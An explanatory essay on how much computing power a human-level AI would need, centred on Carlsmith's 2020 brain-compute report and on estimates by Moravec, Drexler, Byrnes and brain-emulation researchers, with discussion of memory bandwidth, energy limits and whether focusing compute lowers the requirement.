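# How much computing power a general AI needs, and whether focusing it lowers the requirement

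## The two questions and the terms they need

For nearly all of history, the human brain has been the only example of general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve problems in almost any subject. To judge how powerful a computer would need to be to have this ability, researchers have therefore estimated how much computation the brain performs and compared that with what machines can do. Computation as a resource is usually called *compute*.

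People often conflate two claims. The first is that an artificial intelligence (AI) needs about as much compute as a human for its essential operations, meaning the processing that general problem-solving requires. This excludes functions such as smell and breathing, which a brain handles but a machine might skip. The second is that a fixed amount of compute achieves more in focused bursts, on the tasks and moments that need it, than when spread evenly. Neither claim implies the other. An AI might need far less compute than a person and still gain from concentrating it, or it might need exactly as much as a brain and gain nothing because every task already gets as much as it can use.

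A classic source for the claim about human-level compute is the roboticist Hans Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), which estimates the processing power and memory a machine would need to match the brain's general performance. *Power and Presence*, his book chapter of the same year, compares the retina's edge and motion detectors with computer vision programs that do a similar job, then scales the result up to the whole brain to get about 100 trillion instructions per second. The claim about focused bursts owes more to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). Its last part discusses advantages that minds in general could have over evolved ones. For instance, a mind on a computer might divert processing power to the task in hand. The paper also gives a reason to doubt that the brain sets the standard. Evolution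 has no foresight, so it produces good designs more often than the best ones, and human thinking is fitted to vast numbers of neurons that work at only about 200 cycles per second.

### Counting computation

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in a format like scientific notation. Total computation is measured in FLOP, and the rate of computation in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, and a machine a hundred times faster does the same amount in 36 seconds. Estimates of the brain's computing power are rates. The claim about focused bursts concerns what happens when the total stays fixed but the rate goes up for a shorter time, or some tasks get a larger share than others.

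Running compute is what a finished system uses while it works. Training compute is the total used to produce the system, and it is usually far larger, because training a system involves running it over and over. ResNet-152, an image classifier from the 2010s, needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. On a chip that manages 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, labelling the picture takes a ten-thousandth of a second and the training takes 28 hours. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) lists a training total of 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, which would take the same chip about a century. So a country or company could own enough hardware to run a human-level AI long before it owned enough to train one. An estimate of the brain's processing rate is directly relevant only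 to running compute.

Arithmetic is also not the only thing that can hold a machine back. The machine must keep its numbers somewhere and move them to its arithmetic units in time. Engineers call the speed of that movement memory bandwidth, and a short formula, the roofline model, captures its effect:

achievable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (bandwidth × FLOP performed per byte moved)

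The H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and a bandwidth of 3,350 billion bytes per second, according to *Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators* (2025). That is a ratio of about 295 operations per byte, and a program that performs fewer on each byte it fetches leaves part of the chip idle. To produce one token (a word or piece of a word) for a single user, the chip has to read all of an ordinary language model's learned numbers and perform one multiplication and one addition with each. In the common 16-bit format, each number takes up two bytes, so the chip does only one operation per byte. For LLaMA-3 8B, a small model from Meta that fills 16 gigabytes, an H100 spends nearly 5 milliseconds per token on reading and about 0.016 milliseconds on arithmetic.

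Ordinary processors show a milder form of the same imbalance. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) puts a typical desktop or server processor at one trillion FLOP/s and its memory bandwidth at 50 billion bytes per second. The processor can therefore do 20 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, but a model that stores each number in half a byte needs only four operations per byte. Engineers can reduce the imbalance by processing many users' requests at once, because the chip then uses each number it reads for several requests. But the imbalance in the hardware has been growing. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2022 the peak FLOP/s of Nvidia's chips (at 64-bit precision) rose 80-fold, while their bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

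Memory capacity matters too. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich once ran a brain simulation whose connection strengths would have filled 10,000 terabytes, more memory than he had. His program instead regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step, which saved storage but required much more arithmetic. Moravec had sensibly rated his machines and animals on both computing power and memory. Using a FLOP/s figure alone means assuming that the machine's memory is large and fast enough to keep up.

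### Enough, least and "equivalent"

The Izhikevich case and the ResNet figures both come from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), the most thorough study of that question. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. The study remains valuable largely because it defines the question carefully.

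Carlsmith treats a task as a relation between inputs and outputs. His examples have time limits, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour, or reviewing a *Nature* submission within a week. It does not matter whether the machine is conscious. He then looks for a *sufficient budget*, meaning a number of FLOP/s that would be enough, given the right software, for any such task that a human brain can perform. He assumes that memory and bandwidth are adequate.

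If c(p, T) is the FLOP/s that a program p needs to perform a task T, the *minimum budget* for T is the smallest value of c(p, T) among all possible programs that can perform it. A single working program puts an upper limit on that minimum. A lower limit requires an argument that covers every possible program, including those nobody has thought of. It is therefore much easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is necessary, and Carlsmith acknowledges that this asymmetry applies throughout his study.

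He illustrates it with a bridge. Suppose you want to build one across the local river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. The only such bridge you know of is the old one. You count its bricks or, if it is made of steel, estimate how many bricks could replace the steel. Either way, you may become confident that, say, 100,000 bricks are enough. But you will not know the minimum number needed, because you studied one bridge rather than the limits of bridge-building.

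Some tasks may be an exception. The AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected there to be at least some tasks for which the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and also use most of its resources. For those tasks, an estimate of the brain's computation would be close to the minimum needed. Carlsmith did not investigate the idea, so it remains an expert's hunch.

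Most popular comparisons speak of the compute "equivalent" to a brain instead of using either of these terms. "Equivalent" is unclear here, as it would be if someone asked how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. Carlsmith found four things that people might mean by it.

They might mean the least FLOP/s that would match the brain's task performance by any method. That is clear enough, but it is the minimum budget again, and we can't observe it directly in brains or existing AI systems. For example, the caption of Moravec's chart defines each rating by the *smallest* general-purpose computer that could mimic an animal or machine. But his method scales up from vision programs that people happened to have written, so it can at best show how much computing power is enough.

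They might add that the machine must work in a brain-like way, but then someone has to decide how brain-like. Copying every molecule is presumably unnecessary. Perhaps it would be enough to divide the work between two hemispheres as the brain does, and to do everything inside each hemisphere with as little computation as possible, but that again raises the hard question of what the most efficient possible program is. The same difficulty arises even for machines that engineers understand completely. Carlsmith asks the reader to imagine someone playing the video game *Donkey Kong* on a MOS 6502, a simple microprocessor. To play the game "the way the 6502 does it", must another machine reproduce each transistor, or only the logic gates, or only the circuits that add numbers? There is no single right level. Choosing the lowest would greatly overstate the requirement, because imitating a modern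 chip transistor by transistor would take far more FLOP/s than the chip itself delivers.

Or they might mean systems that somebody could find through a given kind of research, training or evolution. Carlsmith's favourite version is the compute that the first human-built systems to match people will use. This is the most useful number for anyone who wants to know when such systems will arrive. But it is hard to estimate from neuroscience, since it depends on what engineers will think of and what training will produce. It could also be far above the minimum.

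The remaining possibility is to say that the brain performs some number of operations per second, as a processor does, but that number depends on what an analyst chooses to treat as a basic operation. Far more ion channels open and close in a brain each second than signals arrive at synapses, the connections between neurons, so counting channels gives a much higher figure. "You can't just pick a thing to count, and count it," Carlsmith writes. A more promising variant defines the brain's computing power as what an infinitely skilled programmer could get out of it. This doesn't work either, at least for now, because there is no clear line between programming a brain and rebuilding it.

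Carlsmith gave up on equivalence and looked for computing budgets that are big enough. Many readers want more from such a comparison, but this is about as much as the evidence supports.

### A calculator, a games console and a 286

The computing power that is enough for a task can be far more than the least the task needs. Steven Byrnes (2023) gives an example in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (artificial general intelligence). Someone who wants to multiply two numbers on a laptop can tell the processor to multiply them, which takes a few clock cycles. They can also have the laptop simulate a pocket calculator's chip, transistor by transistor, while the simulated chip does the multiplication. The simulation gives the right answer but takes orders of magnitude more work (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten), because it has to track thousands of transistors, wires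 and capacitors from moment to moment. A researcher who knew only the simulation would know an amount of computing power sufficient for multiplication, but would greatly overestimate the minimum if they used that amount as an estimate of it.

Byrnes thinks that simulating neurons to get intelligence is like simulating the calculator to multiply two numbers, so he cuts his estimate of the necessary compute by a factor of perhaps 100, a figure he admits he has no justification for. The calculator example shows that simulating a device can take more compute than doing its task directly, but the size of the gap for the brain depends on what neurons are doing. A person who multiplies two long numbers in their head uses an enormous number of neural signals to do what a computer does in one FLOP, so for at least some tasks the brain uses far more processing than necessary. But as Carlsmith remarks,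 evolution never optimised the brain for multiplication, and the gap may be much smaller for tasks like recognising food or a predator.

In a later addition to the essay, Byrnes discussed emulators, programs that let one computer run another's software. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz (million clock cycles per second). By 2011 a programmer had written an emulator designed to reproduce the console exactly, and it strained a 3-gigahertz PC, which had about a thousand times the console's clock speed. In the 1990s people had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs, using less exact emulators that were good enough. Those emulators often needed patches for particular games, and their pictures did not always match the original to the pixel. Emulating a machine down to its transistors takes the most computing power. The fastest computers of 2011 could not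 run *Pong*, a game from 1972, at normal speed this way.

The real gap between the faithful emulator and the good-enough one is wider than the 120-fold difference in clock speed, because a modern processor does more per cycle than an old one. The faithful emulator needs more computing power because it meets a stricter standard of likeness, though anyone watching would have said that both PCs were running the same game. The good-enough emulator's shortcuts broke some games, and the programmers found out which ones needed patches by playing them. Neuroscientists have no comparable test of which details of the brain they can safely leave out.

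Yudkowsky made an extreme claim about the minimum in a conversation that Byrnes quotes. The AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him how much people could gain on existing hardware from better algorithms alone. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence could probably get a mind as capable and quick as a person's to run on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He added a weaker claim, that human progress might level off at running general intelligence on a home computer from 1995, after a hundred or a thousand years of work. In Carlsmith's terms, the first claim concerns the minimum budget, with software from a programmer of unlimited skill, and the second concerns what people could find. Byrnes knew of no written argument for either.

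He did report an objection to the 286, that a machine that sees in real time has to perform at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame, and that this alone would exceed the chip's speed. A small grey picture of 320 by 240 has 76,800 pixels. A basic filter that multiplies nine times and adds nine times per pixel takes a 286 about 180 clock cycles for each one. At 12.5 million cycles per second, the chip needs 1.1 seconds per picture, which is too slow to catch a ball. But the objection applies only to programs that process every pixel. A program that samples one pixel in sixteen needs about 0.07 seconds, and once it has found the ball it can process only that part of the picture. Human vision is similarly selective, and is sharp only near the centre of the visual field.

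Byrnes's own objection is harder to answer. A 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, so no program can hold more information than that in it. He suspects that the world is too complicated for so little knowledge to support human-level ability, and that the chip is too slow to make up for the shortage by working things out each time. This is also a hunch, but it has the right form for an argument about a minimum, because it starts from what the task demands and applies to any program. It lacks a figure for how much a general intelligence has to know.

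The dispute over the 286 does not depend on how much computation a brain performs, so no estimate of that amount could settle it. A sound estimate gives an amount of computing power that is enough if someone can write or train the software. An estimate that left out a process on which thinking depends would not give even that. An estimate could be correct even if a machine matched people with a thousandth of the amount, or if one with ten times the amount failed at simple tasks because it lacked the right program. Anyone who holds that an AI *needs* as much computing power as a brain has to show that no program could do the same tasks with less, and the evidence for that would have to come from the tasks themselves.

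## How much computation the human brain performs

No instrument can measure the brain's FLOP/s, so researchers infer a figure from things they can measure, such as the number of synapses, the brain's energy supply or the arithmetic a program needs to imitate part of the eye. Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of Carlsmith's study, sorts these attempts into four methods. The mechanistic method adds up the arithmetic needed to model the signals between brain cells. The functional method takes a program that does the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole. The limit method derives an upper bound from the brain's energy supply, and the communication method bases its estimate on how much information the brain moves around. The results range from about 10¹² to more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, and a few premises account for most of that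 spread.

### Counting signals

A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down its output fibre (the axon) to its synapses with other neurons. The spike's arrival makes each receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith reasons that a process inside a cell can matter to the brain's performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends. A model that gets the signals right can therefore leave out most of the chemistry. His main calculation is a multiplication:

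synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike = FLOP/s

(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) × (0.1 to 1) × (1 to 100) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷

The synapse count comes from multiplying roughly 100 billion neurons by an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. Carlsmith lists nine earlier estimates that use the same method, published between 1989 and 2017, which range from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations per second. They differ mainly because they use different synapse counts and firing rates. Their rough agreement is weak evidence because a flaw in the method would affect them all.

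Several older estimates assumed that neurons fire very often. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used 100 spikes per second in 1998, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil used 200 in 1999. Some neurons can fire that fast for a while, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for all of them to do so. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) calculated how many spikes the energy supply of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, would support.

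Brain scans show that each gram of cortex burns about 0.40 micromoles of glucose a minute. Each glucose molecule yields about 30 molecules of ATP, the fuel that cells run on, so 475 grams of neocortex use 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules a minute. About half of this drives the pumps that keep sodium and potassium in balance across cell membranes. Most of the pumps' share goes on keeping resting cells ready to fire, which leaves about 3.9 × 10²⁰ molecules a minute for undoing the effects of spikes. A single spike is expensive, because it runs through some ten centimetres of fibre and affects thousands of synapses. Restoring the balance after one takes about 2.2 × 10⁹ molecules. With 19 billion neurons in the neocortex, the average firing rate is

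3.9 × 10²⁰ ÷ (60 seconds × 2.2 × 10⁹ × 1.9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second

or one spike every six seconds. When Lennie chose extreme values that all made spikes look cheaper, the rate rose only to 0.94. At an average of 1.8 spikes per second, on his best estimates, the neocortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 it would use more than the whole body. Bostrom's 100 would require 79 times the normal supply.

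The calculation is uncertain. Lennie estimated the energy each spike uses by scaling up measurements on rats, and other researchers divide up the energy use differently. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015), from a group that researches the future of AI, cites an estimate that signalling uses 80% of the cortex's energy, far above the share Lennie gave to spikes. But even if signalling used all of the cortex's energy, his rate would rise only about eightfold, to 1.3 spikes per second. His figure also covers only the neocortex, which has about a fifth of the brain's neurons, so applying it to the whole brain is an extrapolation.

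Electrode recordings often suggest higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up the more active cells. By one estimate Carlsmith cites, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may fire so rarely that recordings miss them. He gave most weight to the energy figures and settled on 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Some of the neuroscientists he consulted use 10, which would raise the top of his range to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

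### What one signal costs to model

In the simplest model, a spike that reaches a synapse raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount. That takes one addition, or one FLOP. The numbers don't have to be precise, because synapses seem to have few distinguishable strengths, and Carlsmith guesses that eight bits would be enough for each. But real synapses sometimes fail to pass a spike on, and their effect builds up and fades over several milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP per spike to reproduce that rise and fall. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 covers this and leaves room for things he may have missed.

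A model must also compute when each neuron fires. This can add substantially to the computation even though synapses outnumber neurons by a factor of thousands, because a synapse in this model needs no computation until a spike arrives, while a simulation may have to update every neuron a thousand times a second. A simple "integrate-and-fire" neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires when they cross a threshold, takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the flow of ions through the cell membrane, takes about 1.2 million. Carlsmith allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons that gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the same range as for synapses, so including it at most doubles the total.

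The estimate must also cover learning, because a machine that matched people would have to learn new tasks. Carlsmith thinks plausible models of learning fit within his range, partly because many of the changes involved are slower than spikes. The brain also has other signals, including chemicals that spread through whole regions and exchanges with glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. He expects these to add little to the total, even if they matter to thinking, because they are generally slower, less precise or rarer than spikes. Most of the experts with a view on this seemed to agree, though it is a judgement about mechanisms that scientists only partly understand.

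### The case that single neurons do much more

The most serious challenge to these numbers concerns dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives most of its signals. Simple models treat them as wires that carry inputs to the cell body. Real dendrites can combine inputs in complicated ways and produce their own spikes. In one set of recordings from live animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as the cell body.

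In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues tried to measure this complexity by training artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. The successful network had seven layers and needed about 10 million multiplications and 10 million additions per millisecond. Carlsmith calculates that this is 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for a single cell and 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 100 billion cells, which is 20,000 times the top of his main range. When the researchers removed one type of receptor, NMDA, from the model neuron, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was good enough. Most of the difficulty therefore came from one known mechanism.

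Carlsmith did not accept the larger figure, for several reasons. A smaller network might do the same job, and Beniaguev's team thought one would probably be found. Their network also had to reproduce the neuron's voltage and the exact timing of its spikes, though the rest of the brain may need only a rough firing rate. And predicting a system can take far more computation than the system itself could perform, as when a supercomputer forecasts a hurricane. The team suggested a good test, teaching a living neuron a task that such a network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that simple models miss a great deal. Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

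Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a general reason to expect dendrites to add only modestly to the computation required. Dendrites form a tree, so the places where inputs combine cannot outnumber the inputs. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP, and a threshold-like step at the end might take 10 more, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs instead arrive on ten branches, each with its own threshold-like step, the total is 1,120. Even with one branch per input, the total would be only about 11 times higher than with no branches.

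But this argument holds only if the model updates inputs and branches equally often. Carlsmith counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, perhaps once every few seconds. If the branches need updating every millisecond, a neuron with 100 or 1,000 of them could require 100 or 1,000 times as much computation as his lower estimates allow. Dendrites are therefore probably the weakest point in the low estimates.

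Neuroscientists disagree about all this partly because they start from different defaults. Some start with simple models that have worked and want evidence before adding anything, while others start with the cell's full complexity and want evidence before leaving anything out. Experiments can't yet settle the disagreement because nobody can record all the signals reaching a neuron in a living brain along with its response. And as the neuroscientist Eve Marder told Carlsmith, researchers need to know what a circuit is for before they can tell which details matter, and they don't know that for most of the brain.

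### Scaling up from the eye and from working AI

The functional method avoids the question of what neurons do by looking at the job instead. Moravec chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It sends about a million signals to the rest of the brain, each reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and it handles about ten images a second. Robot vision programs took about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement, so matching the retina takes

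100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times the size of the retina, which gives his total of 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. That works out at only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. Moravec acknowledged that this was probably too few to simulate one, and said his estimate was for efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

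However, besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when something expected fails to appear, and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks trained to predict the retina's output do better than many simpler models on natural images. Carlsmith estimates that these networks would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to model a whole retina, which is at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure.

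Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain adds more uncertainty, because the brain is between a thousand and a million times as large, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's figure for the retina then gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain, and the neural networks give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith treats the higher range as weak evidence that his main estimate is too low. The networks may use far more arithmetic than the retina's job requires, and nobody has run one for all of the retina's million output cells.

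Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, applied the same method to AI systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). One of his examples was Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser from the Chinese company Baidu that gave results comparable to a person's while using about 10⁹ FLOP/s. Drexler estimated that people use about a thousandth of the brain for this. The whole brain would then come to

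10⁹ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10¹² FLOP/s

Drexler made similar comparisons for Google's Inception image classifier and its translation system. In each case, a machine that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s had between 10 and 1,000 times the brain's capacity, which puts the brain at 10¹² to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He concluded that such a machine probably equals or exceeds the brain in raw computing power.

Carlsmith's own version, which uses image recognition, depends heavily on its inputs. EfficientNet-B2, a compact image classifier, needs about 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed would take 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. But the classifier sorts pictures into only 1,000 categories and makes mistakes that people don't. Carlsmith supposes that a network as good as a person might need 100 times as much computation, and that the brain uses 1% of its visual cortex for the task. That gives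 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Other values he considers possible give results from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He calls these inputs "very made-up". Drexler's lower figures depend on treating the AI systems of the time as roughly equal to the parts of the brain he compared them with. If those parts do much more than those systems did, as the visual cortex certainly does, the same data give a higher number.

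### The energy limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. For each bit, it is

E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, this comes to 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

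Ordinary computers erase bits whenever they do arithmetic. An ideal machine that erased only one bit per FLOP could perform 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s on the brain's power. The limit falls to about 10²¹ FLOP/s at eight bits per FLOP, and to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for circuits that multiply the way today's chips do.

Treating one of these numbers as a ceiling for the brain requires assuming that reproducing the brain's work takes no more FLOP than the number of bits the brain could erase. This has to be assumed because the brain may not do anything that resembles a FLOP, and a machine can in theory perform computations of any complexity while erasing very few bits. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident in the assumption, mostly because the brain's hardware is so far from ideal. A typical spike in the cortex uses 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ times the energy kT, and few people think that one spike does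 the useful work of billions of operations. Carlsmith thinks the ceiling probably holds but doesn't think physics alone establishes it.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre would be surprised if evolution had not brought the brain within a couple of orders of magnitude of Landauer's limit, which would put it near 10²⁰ bit erasures per second. Byrnes replies in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that the brain uses much of its energy to move signals. An axon spends energy along its whole length to carry a spike, without erasing any bits. Landauer's formula sets no minimum energy for this, so the brain's energy use is poor evidence of how much it computes.

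### Communication

Moving information takes up much of the brain's energy and space, and it is easier to measure than computation. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compares brains with supercomputers on this basis. TEPS stands for "traversed edges per second", a benchmark in which a computer searches a huge random network and engineers count how many connections it follows each second. In the brain, the equivalent event is a spike crossing a synapse:

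(1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses) × (0.1 to 2 spikes per second) = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

The fastest computer on this benchmark in 2014, Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, reached 0.23 × 10¹⁴ traversed edges per second (TEPS), near the low end of the brain's estimated range. To convert that range into FLOP/s, AI Impacts examined eight leading supercomputers, which performed about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every TEPS. A brain with the same ratio would perform 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

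AI Impacts presents this estimate as a fairly independent check on others, but it starts from the same product of synapses and firing rates as the mechanistic method. Its result is higher mainly because it allows over 500 FLOP per signal, compared with Carlsmith's 1 to 100. That ratio comes from supercomputers, and brains might balance computation and communication very differently, especially since they seem to devote so much of their resources to communication. Christiano made a rough comparison with a single graphics chip, Nvidia's V100, and judged that the brain's capacity to move information was similar or somewhat worse. By the same logic, the brain would then perform 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 100 because they compare the brain with different machines.

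### Carlsmith's conclusion

According to Open Philanthropy's summary, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. A single H100 chip performs almost 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at its peak.

He relied most on the mechanistic method, and within it he found the reasons for going below 10¹³ more persuasive than those for going above 10¹⁷. Neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, so modelling each one may be unnecessary. Counting the parts of a human-made computer in the same way would overstate its power. Evolution was also limited to slow, unreliable cells and a tight range of sizes and energy budgets, and it could not redesign the brain from scratch.

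Carlsmith's probabilities are personal degrees of belief. He cautions that he isn't a neuroscientist, that experts have reached no consensus, and that he didn't try to consult a representative sample of them. He suspects that the people who agreed to talk to him leaned towards low estimates. His figures estimate how much computing power would be enough to match the brain, which may be more than the minimum needed.

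### Simulating the brain in detail

Much higher figures come from research on whole brain emulation, the project of copying a brain into a computer. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, define an emulation as a model that matches the brain's outputs by reproducing its internal causes and effects at some chosen level of detail. A machine that only has to perform the same tasks can ignore those inner workings. The best-known estimates for emulation come from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who worked out the cost at different levels. Carlsmith cites these:

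| What the model tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| The chemicals of cell metabolism | 10²⁵ |
| The states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

Zanichelli and colleagues give the roadmap's range as 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, which leaves out the most extreme case. With or without that case, the spread comes almost entirely from how much detail is simulated. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, the consensus was that a successful emulation would need a level of detail between spiking neurons and cell metabolism, or 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The attendees may not be typical of neuroscientists, and they were judging what it takes to copy a brain rather than to match its performance.

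The figure of 10¹⁸ for spiking neurons is still ten times the top of Carlsmith's range, even though both describe neurons that exchange spikes. The gap is largely because many simulations update every synapse at fixed intervals, even when no spike has arrived. Updating 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses a thousand times a second takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates. Only 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive in that second, so most updates are to synapses where nothing has changed. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations typically use an even shorter interval, a tenth of a millisecond. They estimate that an "event-driven" program, which updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, would cut the total by a few orders of magnitude. The saving is smaller in dense, very active networks, because keeping track of all the events takes up much of the machine's time. Hodgkin–Huxley neurons are also hard to simulate this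 way because their state changes continuously.

Zanichelli and colleagues examined the hardware needed to run two fairly simple kinds of brain model. The more complex kind divides each neuron into five connected parts to capture some of what dendrites do. They found that a fruit fly's brain would fit on one modern graphics chip, while a human brain would need a cluster close in size to the largest used for AI. One group has already used 14,000 chips to run a simplified model on a human scale. At the scale of mammals, the main obstacles are now computer memory and the connections between chips, rather than arithmetic. Neither kind of model includes the lasting changes at synapses that people need to form new memories, so even the more complex kind would lack that ability.

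Studies of small animals may eventually show which details matter. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, yet in 2020 Stephen Larson, who worked on simulating it, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of its nervous system's biological behaviour. By 2025, models based on the worm's wiring reproduced some specific behaviours, and models of the whole fly brain reproduced the known activity of some circuits. Zanichelli and colleagues currently consider the hardware requirements "radically uncertain". They propose collecting complete data on wiring, activity and molecules from the same individual worms, fish and flies, then testing which features a faithful model needs. This would replace some guesswork about dendrites and chemical signals with evidence.

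### One gaming card or a hundred

Byrnes thinks the requirement is much lower. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run a human-level AI at human speed. He sets a high standard for "human-level", requiring the AI to do new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, but he assumes that people have already spent about three years making the software more efficient.

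Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's multiplication and changes two inputs. He uses 10¹⁴ synapses because he traces the figure of 10¹⁵ to an unexplained number in a talk and to a calculation that rounded up several times and treated all neurons as large cortical cells. He also allows one FLOP per spike, because some of what dendrites do looks to him like simple logic that would take less than that. These changes lower the top of the range a thousandfold, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is slightly more than the 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s an RTX 4090 performs. Byrnes regards 10¹⁴ as a very conservative upper limit because it doesn't include his unproven hundredfold reduction for software that doesn't need to simulate neurons.

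Memory is harder to estimate. Moravec assumed that each of 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, which makes 100 terabytes, thousands of times what a graphics card holds. Byrnes started instead from how much a person knows. He guessed that GPT-3 would compress to about 100 gigabytes and that it held 100 times as much verbal and factual knowledge as any human, so a person's knowledge of that kind would fill one gigabyte. About a tenth of the cortex seems to store it, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. As a check, he calculated that this equals 100 bits of permanent memory per second for 25 years, which seemed to him, if anything, too high.

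In June 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who was said to have memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Compressed text of that length might take up only 3 gigabytes, but Peek also knew phone books, which compress badly, and nobody knows how much visual detail he remembered. Byrnes left his 75% unchanged, but the higher limit matters because the RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory. The card can read 1,000 gigabytes per second, so it could go through a 10-gigabyte store 100 times a second. A 100-gigabyte store wouldn't fit on the card, and even at the same speed it could be read only ten times a second. Byrnes expects that an AI would need to look up only a small part of its knowledge at any moment, as people seem to do, since they sometimes need a hint to recall something.

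The AI writer Jacob Cannell accepts the figure of 10¹⁴ signals per second but denies that one graphics card could handle them. Graphics cards reach their top speed only when they multiply large, full tables of numbers. Each neuron connects to only a small share of those around it, so a table of all the possible connections would be mostly zeros. Cannell estimates that this table would have 10¹⁵ entries and that the card would have to work through it 100 times a second, which takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A program could skip the zeros and fetch only the connections it needs, but at about one byte per operation it would have to read 10¹⁴ bytes per second. An RTX 4090 reads 10¹², so the program would need about 100 cards. Cannell has argued elsewhere that training would take around 1,000.

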